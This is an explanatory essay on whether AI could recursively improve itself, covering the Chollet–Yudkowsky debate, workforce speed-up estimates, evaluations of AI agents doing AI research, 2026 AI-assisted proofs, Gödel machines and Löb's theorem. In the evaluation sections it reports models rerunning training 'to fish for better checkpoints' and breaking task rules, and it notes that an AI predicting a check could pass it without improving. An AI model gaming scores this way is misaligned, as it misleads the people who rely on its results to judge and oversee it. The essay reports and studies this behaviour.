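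Chollet also argues that if brains were the limiting factor, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he had not met the right problem at the right time. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or 10,000 times faster than average. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that does not show that humans can't. This reply is convincing, because differences within such a narrow range are little evidence about minds outside it.

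The disagreement about how much one mind can do compared with a whole civilisation is harder to settle. Yudkowsky says that Chollet's argument needs a general rule that no single agent can go much further than civilisation has gone, and that chess and Go programs are already counterexamples. One person can sometimes beat a crowd too, as Garry Kasparov did in a chess game against thousands of people who planned their moves together online. But a game has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can generate its own practice and score it. AI researchers have to decide what to test and what would count as progress, and a test may take weeks of computing. People also designed AlphaGo Zero, and Yudkowsky himself says that the rapid progress in Go involved nothing he would call a seed AI. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can overtake accumulated human knowledge in one field, but not that it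 can redesign itself.

Chollet's last argument is that civilisation already improves itself without exploding. Science produces technology, which gives scientists better instruments and computers. Yet in the interview he says that science consumes exponentially growing resources while its output grows only linearly, because each improvement exposes a new bottleneck. He cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years and found no upward trend.

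Yudkowsky answers that people must have got round the bottlenecks, because the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly accepts that recent science has progressed linearly, but blames human bureaucracies. Economic output is a poor measure of problem-solving, since it also rises when there are more workers and machines. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, takes a position between Yudkowsky and Chollet. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but thinks that science has accelerated because its results become tools for further science. In his view, even a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

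Chollet denies that self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion, not that it is possible. According to The Decoder, his laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build AI that improves itself through experience. The slow progress of science is evidence about whether improvements compound, but it offers little evidence about whether a human-level AI could understand itself.

### What software has that brains lack

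Yampolskiy lists about a dozen advantages that could help an AI to improve itself where people have failed. Several bear directly on self-redesign:

- Exact copies. Every new person has to learn from the beginning, which takes decades. Once an AI has learned to do research, engineers can duplicate it along with everything it knows.
- Speed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person. Walsh objects that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that with thousands of years of training it might, which nobody can check. The objection matters less for a human-level AI, which can already do the work and would simply finish sooner.
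- Readable and editable parts. Engineers can read every weight in a language model and change any of them, which no surgeon can do with the connections in a living brain. Source code is also much quicker to modify than DNA.
- Cheap repeated tests. Anyone who altered an embryo's genes to raise its intelligence would have to wait about twenty years to see the adult result, even if such an experiment were ethical. An AI could change a copy of itself, test the copy and delete it if it did worse. If each trial took a month, it could run 240 in a row in those twenty years.

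Copying and speed let an AI do more research. Editing and testing help more with the complexity barrier, because they let an AI improve by trial and error.

### One researcher and a thousand fast copies

A researcher works about 2,000 hours a year. An AI that is exactly as good as the researcher, thinks ten times as fast and never stops would do the equivalent of 87,600 hours of human work in a year, about 44 times as much. A thousand copies would do about 44,000 times as much.

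The project would not go 44,000 times faster, because part of the year goes on waiting for experiments to run on computers that are no faster than before. If waiting takes up a fraction w of the original project and the thinking gets done s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

| Share of the project spent waiting | Speed-up with one fast copy | Speed-up with 1,000 fast copies |
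|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 43,800 |
| 1% | 31 | 100 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If waiting takes up a tenth of the year, a thousand copies are only about ten times as fast as the researcher, and a single copy is nearly as fast. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers running 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster, which corresponds to a waiting share of about 2% in this formula. In the comments on software engineer Steve Newman's essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an OpenAI employee guesses that colleagues who were 100 times faster would get through their current research about 10 times as fast, which corresponds to a share of about 9%. These percentages are rough because both guesses allow for changes in how the researchers would work, such as running smaller experiments.

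The example assumes that each copy has the researcher's judgement in every part of the job, that the thinking divides perfectly among a thousand copies, and that running them takes no computing power away from the experiments. It also assumes that the copies have different ideas. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recursive improvement needs diversity, which the copies may lack because today's AI agents are many instances of the same trained model. A thousand copies could all overlook the same mistake. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the waiting time as fixed, although a fast researcher might find experiments that need less waiting.

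### Newman's case against an explosion

Newman (2023) makes a similar estimate for a whole AI company. He starts from ChatGPT's reported 100 million users and supposes that the company devotes twice the computing power ChatGPT was using to running AI researchers. If each user accounts for a minute a day, that would run about 140,000 copies at once. Each copy works round the clock, about four times a person's hours, and Newman expects better focus and communication to raise the total to the equivalent of perhaps a million people. He estimates that about 10,000 people would have contributed to the first such AI, so the research workforce would in effect grow 100-fold. A workforce this large no longer seems remote. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written with 2026 in view, forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading American lab will grow to tens and then hundreds of thousands,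 most of it AI.

Even so, Newman expects this large but finite number of human-level AIs to produce "progress, but probably not a singularity". Computing power for experiments would not grow as fast as the workforce, so many ideas would go untested. Further improvements would be harder to find, and training on text written by people would be unlikely to take models beyond human ability. He can imagine progress doubling for several years, or AI only maintaining the existing pace. If AI were significantly better than the typical researcher at a leading lab, he finds both a rapid feedback loop and a stall conceivable.

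The OpenAI employee thought a tenfold acceleration was likely when human-level AI first arrived, and much larger ones soon after as the AIs became more intelligent. The employee also argued that AIs could use one another's work as training data, much as mathematicians learn from one another's proofs. Newman replied that he was claiming only that the feedback loop might fizzle out.

Newman's point about training data has held up least well. Salvaggio attributes many recent gains in coding and mathematics to training that rewards answers for passing an automatic check, so people don't need to write the solutions. The objection that further improvements are difficult to find remains unresolved. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

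Newman's argument is about whether successful improvements would come fast enough to compound. It does not depend on AIs failing to understand themselves, because the AIs he describes can do everything that human AI researchers do.

### Too little intelligence or too little access

Human history is good evidence that human-level ability doesn't automatically bring self-understanding. People have had that ability all along, and even large scientific institutions can't yet explain how a genome gives rise to an intelligent adult. A human-level AI might be just as ignorant of how its own abilities arise.

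But people have lacked access as well as understanding. For nearly all of their history they could not read their genes, and they still can't copy a mind, alter the copy and compare the two. People may have failed to redesign themselves because they had too little intelligence, too little access or both. We can't tell which from the human case, because nobody has had human intelligence together with the access that software allows. The brain emulations that Chalmers discusses would come close to a test, since an emulated physicist could experiment on spare copies.

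Engineers can inspect every weight in a language model but still can't explain many of its abilities. They have nevertheless improved these models repeatedly. An AI working on its successor would be much more like these engineers than like a person trying to rewrite their own DNA. If it were good enough at research, it could make progress without understanding itself.

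## AI agents tested as research scientists

An AI that designed its own successor would be doing AI research, so skill at AI research matters most for the first condition. The usual definition of human-level AI is a poor guide to this skill, since a system can be good at coding and proving theorems but bad at choosing experiments. In 2026, AI helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, while agents working on ordinary machine learning questions wrote papers that experts rejected.

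### Shadow evaluations

Most tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve, and a program grades the result. These tests don't measure how well the agent decides what to study or when to give up. Some companies have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review, but this is a noisy measure. In two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

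Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used another method, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. Those authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

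The team used two papers. One is about whether engineers can break a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other is about an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data have made the predictions materially less accurate. The agent was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, running in a harness called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for graphics processors (GPUs) to run experiments, and full internet access. It could delegate work to other agents and request AI reviews of its drafts.

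Both graders rejected the result.

| Criterion | Persona paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly for logistics. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders found the agents' first ideas sensible and close to their own early ideas.

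The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. On the alarm question, the agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not solve the problem. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, its grader, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review.

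The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither abandoned its approach and started again.

Kirgis and colleagues also tried AI self-improvement on a small scale. After pilot runs, they asked Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, to fix the harness so that the same failures would not recur. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the underlying problems.

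Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question themselves in their own way. Some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is not imminent, which they disclose. But the failures don't seem to come from one model or harness. When the team gave the alarm question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, it made most of the same mistakes, although it found real data to work with. It also managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. There is good evidence that these models could not carry out these two projects alone, but it can't show how many other projects they would fail at.

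### A similar test with newer models

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test run by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a method of post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into a more useful one. Owen and Bye compared the gains from the agents' methods with the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

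Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for its slower training and excluded the parts that broke the rules. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its transcript, Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues did not find their agents inflating their results this way, perhaps because the agents were asked to write a paper rather than raise a score.

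*Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of agents on open scientific problems, points out that when an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. Owen and Bye's results suggest that both are problems. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released during the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Fable 5 was given its full text in a separate run, but none of the three models matched the original result. The engineering that went smoothly in the shadow evaluations may therefore have been easier than the engineering needed to match that result.

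These tests may understate what AI can do. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have held it back in Owen and Bye's test too. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Mathematics in the same year

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The announcement set off a dispute over how much credit people and machines each deserved (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that tightly limits how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a standard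 estimate.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from earlier ones. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also put its Navier–Stokes result into Lean. Lean can't detect whether someone has stated the wrong theorem, so people check that separately. Experts had already examined the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's shared library. The organisations behind Lean and the library certified the proof within a day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

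Claude worked with Alpöge on the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

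So the failures in the shadow evaluations can't be due to a general inability to produce new ideas. The comparison is imperfect, since the proof came several months later and with an expert's guidance, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had no scientific guide. But the two kinds of problem also differ in a way that favours mathematics.

### Why a proof is easier to judge

Riemann posed the question in 1859, and a program can now check whether an answer is correct. The faster of the two checkers could check a proof of that size about 3,100 times in a week. In the persona study, the agent's last experiment took nine hours on three GPUs, so those GPUs could run about 18 such experiments in a week. Each would show only whether one method worked in one setting. Deciding whether the method was worth studying takes judgement, and experts who review the same paper often disagree.

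A fast, reliable check helps an AI in two ways. While working on a problem, it can try many steps and discard the wrong ones. During training, engineers can reward it for every attempt that passes. Neither works well if the only judge is an expert who needs days to read a paper.

An automatic judge of research quality would remove much of this difference, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that it could drive quick progress. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, although one outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early versions. All the drafts were bad, so the rejections were correct, but they don't show whether the agents' reviewer can recognise good research or simply rejects everything.

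A proof can pass its checks before anyone understands it. Alpöge, for example, released the code for one without a paper to explain it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists that month's results by how "digested" they are, starting with a fluid flow result that already has a human-readable proof. Similarly, an AI could confirm by experiment that a training method is better before anyone knew why it worked, provided the experiment measured the right thing.

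### AI research with a score

AI agents do better at AI research when they have a score to improve. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours and one GPU to improve a small language model, and a program scores the resulting model. In issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025 and that Opus 4.6 held the record at 23.2% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Opus 5 has since reached 34.1% and Fable 5 41.8%.

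The human baseline is 51.1%. Locus, a research harness built by the start-up Intology, raised Opus 5's score by more than ten points, to 44.7%, without changing the model. On a version of the test without the usual limits, Locus reached 51.6%, but it used over 4,000 GPU-hours, at least 400 times the standard allowance. Clark expects AI to pass the human baseline on the standard test before the end of 2026. Even then, people would have chosen the goal and written the scoring program.

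Newer models also seem to do more than adjust settings. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas. Opus 4.8 was the main model in the shadow evaluations, so a newer model might come up with better ideas there too.

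AI agents can fail at tasks even when there is a clear test of success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its agents. They complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but they fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). AI can therefore be good at coding in general but weak at a kind of coding that AI companies need.

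### Research taste

Researchers call the ability to pick good questions and promising experiments "taste". Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested it in political science. They had 19 models propose studies of American politics, and asked graders to compare each proposal with a summary of a published paper by James Snyder, a leading figure in the field. The graders, who did not know which was which, preferred GPT-4's research designs only 9% of the time, but preferred those of almost every leading model released in 2026 more than half the time. They still mostly found Snyder's questions more valuable.

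This looks like the same gap between method and judgement, but Hall and Myers are cautious about that conclusion because their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. If experts can't agree on what good taste is, a low score for taste may be weak evidence about the models, and engineers will also find it hard to train models for taste.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment in AI research itself, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. Hall and Myers mention a more favourable analysis by a group called P-Zero, which concluded that AI's "experimental research taste" in AI research had doubled every three months since December 2025 and surpassed that of a human expert. This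 is hard to reconcile with Owen and Bye's results from October, unless a model can choose single experiments well but manage a whole project badly.

### What AI researchers expected

In August and September 2025, before any of these results, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers about automating AI research. They came from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly expected agents to improve at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but their predictions differed on what would happen after that.

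Academic researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers may know more because they work with unreleased systems, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join such companies. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations. The figure of 20 out of 25 also doesn't measure how likely an explosion is, since someone can think an event is improbable and still rank it among the gravest risks.

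Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve their best coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, tests by outsiders will tend to lag behind what AI can do.

### Improving AI from below the human level

AI has already begun to improve AI, though it does not match people at everything. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Anthropic uses Claude to speed up its own research. The process can therefore start before AI reaches human level, which is the first condition as usually stated.

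An intelligence explosion also requires progress to keep accelerating, and relying on people for some of the work could limit that. Suppose that choosing directions and judging results take up a fifth of a research project's time, and that only people can do them well. If AI did everything else 100 times faster, the whole project would go only about 4.8 times as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the shadow evaluations, make the same general point in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They expect quick gains where success is easy to measure, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that these alone would lead to an explosion.

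That depends on how much of AI progress consists of raising scores, which Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know. A cheaper training run or a more accurate model is a measurable gain, and an AI that found enough such gains might never need much research taste. But someone has to notice when a new kind of work has become important. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of the practice environments in which models now learn by trial and reward. Their value was unclear until they proved useful.

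The first condition is therefore better stated as human-level ability at AI research, including as much judgement about which directions to pursue as that research turns out to need. An AI could meet this condition while remaining worse than people at law or medicine, and it could fail the condition even if it matched people at most intellectual tasks.

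## The Gödel machine and the need for self-understanding

An AI could match people at AI research and still know little about itself. "Self-understanding" covers three kinds of knowledge, and a system can have one without the others:

- Design knowledge concerns the system's construction: the layout of the network, the training program and the data. A language model can learn some of this from published papers, and its developer could supply the rest as files.
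- Mechanistic knowledge concerns how the system's weights produce its behaviour. Researchers have a little of this for current models. In one study that Zhang and colleagues review, Ferrando and colleagues found features inside a model that separate the people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. By altering these features, they changed how often the model made things up.
- Introspection is access to one's own internal states as they occur, without working them out from the outside.

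A person with a toothache knows about the pain through introspection but may know nothing about how teeth work, which the dentist understands without feeling the pain. To predict what a change to itself will do, an AI needs something like the dentist's knowledge. Knowledge of its own design would show it what it could change, and introspection might give it hints about what was going wrong.

### How a Gödel machine works

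*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

The machine has a single life of T steps. At step t, its goal is to maximise

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

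where r is the reward at each step and E is the expected value, given what the machine has to go on about its environment. It works as follows:

1. Programmers load two programs that run side by side. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The searcher looks for improvements to both programs.
2. The programmers also supply axioms, which are statements that the searcher may take for granted. The axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's own initial code.
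3. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. These can extend a proof only with axioms, valid inferences and direct readings of the machine's memory, so they can't produce an invalid proof. Each also writes a candidate rewrite of the machine.
4. The searcher waits for a proof of one particular kind of statement: that switching to the rewrite at a time t₁ gives a higher u than carrying on without it.
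5. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the rewrite, which may change the solver, the axioms or the searcher itself.

The machine doesn't always have to calculate u to prove that one choice is better. Suppose it has 10¹² steps left and uses a tenth of them on one subroutine of the searcher. A rewrite that takes a million steps and doubles the subroutine's speed will save 5 × 10¹⁰ steps, 50,000 times as many as it takes. The rewrite is worth making in almost any environment where extra computing time is useful.

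Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal". Carrying on without the rewrite includes continuing the search, so the proof in step 4 also shows that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the searcher would find later. The rewrite is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms and searcher, so it isn't necessarily the best possible program.

Salib thinks an AI would hold back from improving itself because a more capable successor might have different goals. The design also deals with this problem. A Gödel machine may change its measure of reward only if it can prove that the change is better by the present measure. It won't necessarily become more intelligent, though. Schmidhuber points out that if the way to maximise reward is to repeat one simple action for ever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

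Schmidhuber requires the machine to prove the value of a change before making it, rather than simply try it, because the value of a way of behaving may depend on the whole of the machine's remaining life. A full test would take up that entire life, so the machine could run only one. A proof can establish the result beforehand.

A Gödel machine therefore has all three kinds of self-understanding, at least in part. Its axioms describe its design, it can read most of its own memory as it runs, and it works out by proof what its code will do. It cannot read some values accurately because reading them changes them. This machine needs self-understanding, but only because Schmidhuber required a proof for every change. The design does not show that a machine with a less strict rule would fail.

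### Why none has worked at scale

The first difficulty is the time it takes to find a proof. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time equal to the probability of producing that program by choosing instructions at random. If there are ten possible instructions, a useful program 20 instructions long gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search will take about 10²³ steps, or roughly three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine could later replace this searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher has to find the first replacement. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems programmers should add to the axioms to help it get started.

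The searcher also has to reason about itself while it runs. MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) is an interview with a researcher in Schmidhuber's group who was trying to build a Gödel machine. Steunebrink had written a system called Sleight, in which a program can stop and inspect itself at about 50 million points a second on an ordinary desktop. He considered that part solved. But standard automated reasoning methods assume that what they reason about doesn't change, while a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes its own theorem prover. Steunebrink was "not too optimistic" that one could start such a machine and sit back. He was also working on a system that would develop more as a child does, under supervision, with tests and corrections.

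One objection to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was that theorem proving is too hard for machines. The AI proofs of 2026 have weakened that objection. But unlike the Riemann hypothesis, the claim "this training method will produce a better researcher" has no exact statement, and nobody has a set of axioms about the world from which to prove it. Schmidhuber replies that one can add the axioms of probability and prove theorems about expected reward. He is right, but such a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions about the environment.

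The machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. That would exclude most of what has improved language models, which engineers adopted because it did well in experiments. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical systems inspired by the Gödel machine have replaced proof with statistical estimates. Schmidhuber himself helped design one of them. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code, and reports that an agent's score on a coding test is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement.

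### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine that replaces its searcher needs grounds for trusting the new one. In 2013 Yudkowsky and the logician Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that a theorem by Martin Löb makes such grounds hard to establish, even if both searchers reason perfectly.

Take a formal proof system S that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □A for "S can prove A". One would like S to be able to show, for every statement A, that

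□A → A,

meaning that if S can prove A, then A is true. Löb's theorem is that S can prove □A → A only if it can already prove A. Let A be the statement 0 = 1. If S could prove that a proof of 0 = 1 would make it true, S would also prove 0 = 1, and nobody should believe anything else it proved. So a consistent system can't establish in general that its own proofs are reliable.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives an example. A machine M is allowed to perform an action once it has proved a statement A. To save time, M builds an assistant that searches for proofs using the same proof system. The assistant reports that it has proved A. M can be sure that A is provable, but it can't conclude that A is true, so it can't perform the action. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already has every reason to expect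 the proof to pass.

This is a nuisance with an assistant but a much worse problem with a successor, because M can't check proofs that the successor hasn't written yet. M would have to show in advance that whatever the successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules this out if the successor reasons as M does. M could show this for a successor with a suitably weaker proof system, but that successor could show it only for one with a still weaker system. Each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what an intelligence explosion requires.

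M still faces the difficulty even though it has a complete description of the assistant and of its own proof system, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of self-understanding.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to change M's instructions so that a proof that A is provable permits M to act, just as a proof of A does. Weaver shows that this solves the problem of the assistant but not some harder ones. Suppose that M may act if a statement A(n) is true for every number n. M might prove that each case is provable without being able to prove the general statement. For example, let A(n) be "n is not the code number of a proof that 0 = 1". S can prove that it can prove every case, but it can't prove the general statement, because that would mean proving its own consistency.

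Weaver's own solution replaces truth with "assertibility", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. His system allows one to infer "A is assertible" from A, but has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". Without that rule the paradoxes don't arise, and the system can prove that every one of its theorems is assertible. Weaver also proves that if the starting arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. M can then act on whatever its successor finds assertible. But M never concludes that these statements are true, so its designers must decide that assertibility is good enough for action.

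Others change the logic of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent when the agents can reason about themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem.

A more promising route for AI is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. The first result concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan of action at once, to maximise expected utility. Such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, if the outcome depends only on what it does and not on how it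 thinks. This is because it could instead plan whatever behaviour the modification would produce.

Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent can plan everything in one enormous calculation. An agent that decides step by step must also assume, in effect, that its choices already fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Their results, which they present as sketches, are also about stability rather than growth. The agent has no reason to modify itself, partly because it already chooses as well as it can, whereas an AI in an intelligence explosion would modify itself to think better.

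The remaining option is to test the successor instead of proving anything about it. This avoids Löb's theorem, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the check is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

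A perfect check is possible if there are finitely many candidates and each runs for a limited time, but it only covers the score within that time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise this score but lower the true quality. Similarly, a company that tested every new agent for an hour could approve a series of agents that each did slightly better than the last in the first hour but slightly worse over a month.

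These are worst cases, and a check could still be right about nearly all the changes that a real AI would propose. Schmidhuber similarly argues that such theorems concern infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. The worst case is more relevant if the AI can predict the check, since it may then learn to pass it without improving.

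The Löb obstacle matters less for language models than its prominence suggests. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* points out that a language model is not a formal theory, so results such as Löb's apply to it only where it acts as a theorem prover. An AI company that tests its next model and releases it if the scores are good doesn't face the obstacle, but it also doesn't get the guarantee a proof would give.

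### Von Neumann's threshold

If an AI can do without proof, it may still need to understand itself in some other way. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does, starting from work by the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s. Machines normally make things simpler than themselves, while living things produce offspring that are as complex as they are and, over time, more complex. Von Neumann thought that this limit on machines held only below a critical size, above which they could make things as complex as themselves or more so, and the process could "become explosive".

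He designed a machine that could copy itself. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier, which duplicates blueprints, and a controller. Its own blueprint describes all three. The controller runs the copier to duplicate the blueprint, runs the constructor to build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. Because the machine uses the same blueprint twice, first as something to copy and then as instructions, the blueprint doesn't need to contain a picture of itself, which would have to contain another picture, and so on for ever.

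A one-line program in the language Python can do the same with its own text:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text in quotation marks is the blueprint. The last command replaces %r with a quoted copy of that text, turns %% into %, and prints the result, which is the whole line again.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem of which this is one case. Let f be any computable procedure that turns one program into another. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does:

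φₑ = φ_f(e),

where φ stands for what a program computes. In practice, this means that one can write a program as though it already had its own source code to work with. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for at most T steps, scores the simulated run and changes the code in the light of the score. By Kleene's theorem, some program does all this to itself. It outputs a new version, which can do the same in turn. The limit of T steps is there because the procedure has to finish.

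This neat construction shows how little self-description achieves alone. The Python line contains a perfect description of itself but can't predict what deleting a bracket would do. In the larger program, all the improvement comes from the procedures for scoring and changing, and the construction assumes that somebody has supplied good ones.

### What the introspection threshold rests on

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can describe and simulate itself in this way. They call this the "introspection threshold" and offer several kinds of support for it.

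| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A program can contain its own description and simulate itself | Proof, from Kleene's theorem |
| Such a program can turn itself, step by step, into any other program | Proof, using an evaluator that accepts every change |
| A self-contained system that can deliberately change every part of itself must contain a description of itself and a means of reading it | Proof, given two assumptions |
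| No procedure can always tell whether a change is an improvement | Proof |
| Language models face a threshold like von Neumann's | Analogy |
| Current models have only "quasi-introspection" | A reading of experiments |
| Lasting self-improvement without human help requires introspection | Conjecture |

The third claim is the closest to a proof that self-understanding is necessary. A system that can make any change to itself must be able to make the empty change, which means writing out its entire code unaltered. A finite program can't hold a complete literal copy of itself as one of its own parts, so it must store a description and expand it, as the Python line does.

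The two assumptions are that nobody gives the system its own code and that the system computes each change itself. Random mutation would violate the second. The first is easy to violate in practice, because a company can give an AI agent a copy of its weights and training program. Such a system is not fully autonomous by Zhang and colleagues' definition, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require that kind of autonomy. An agent that reads its code from a disk could improve just as quickly as one that generates the same code internally. It also doesn't need to be able to change every part of itself, as long as the parts it can change matter enough.

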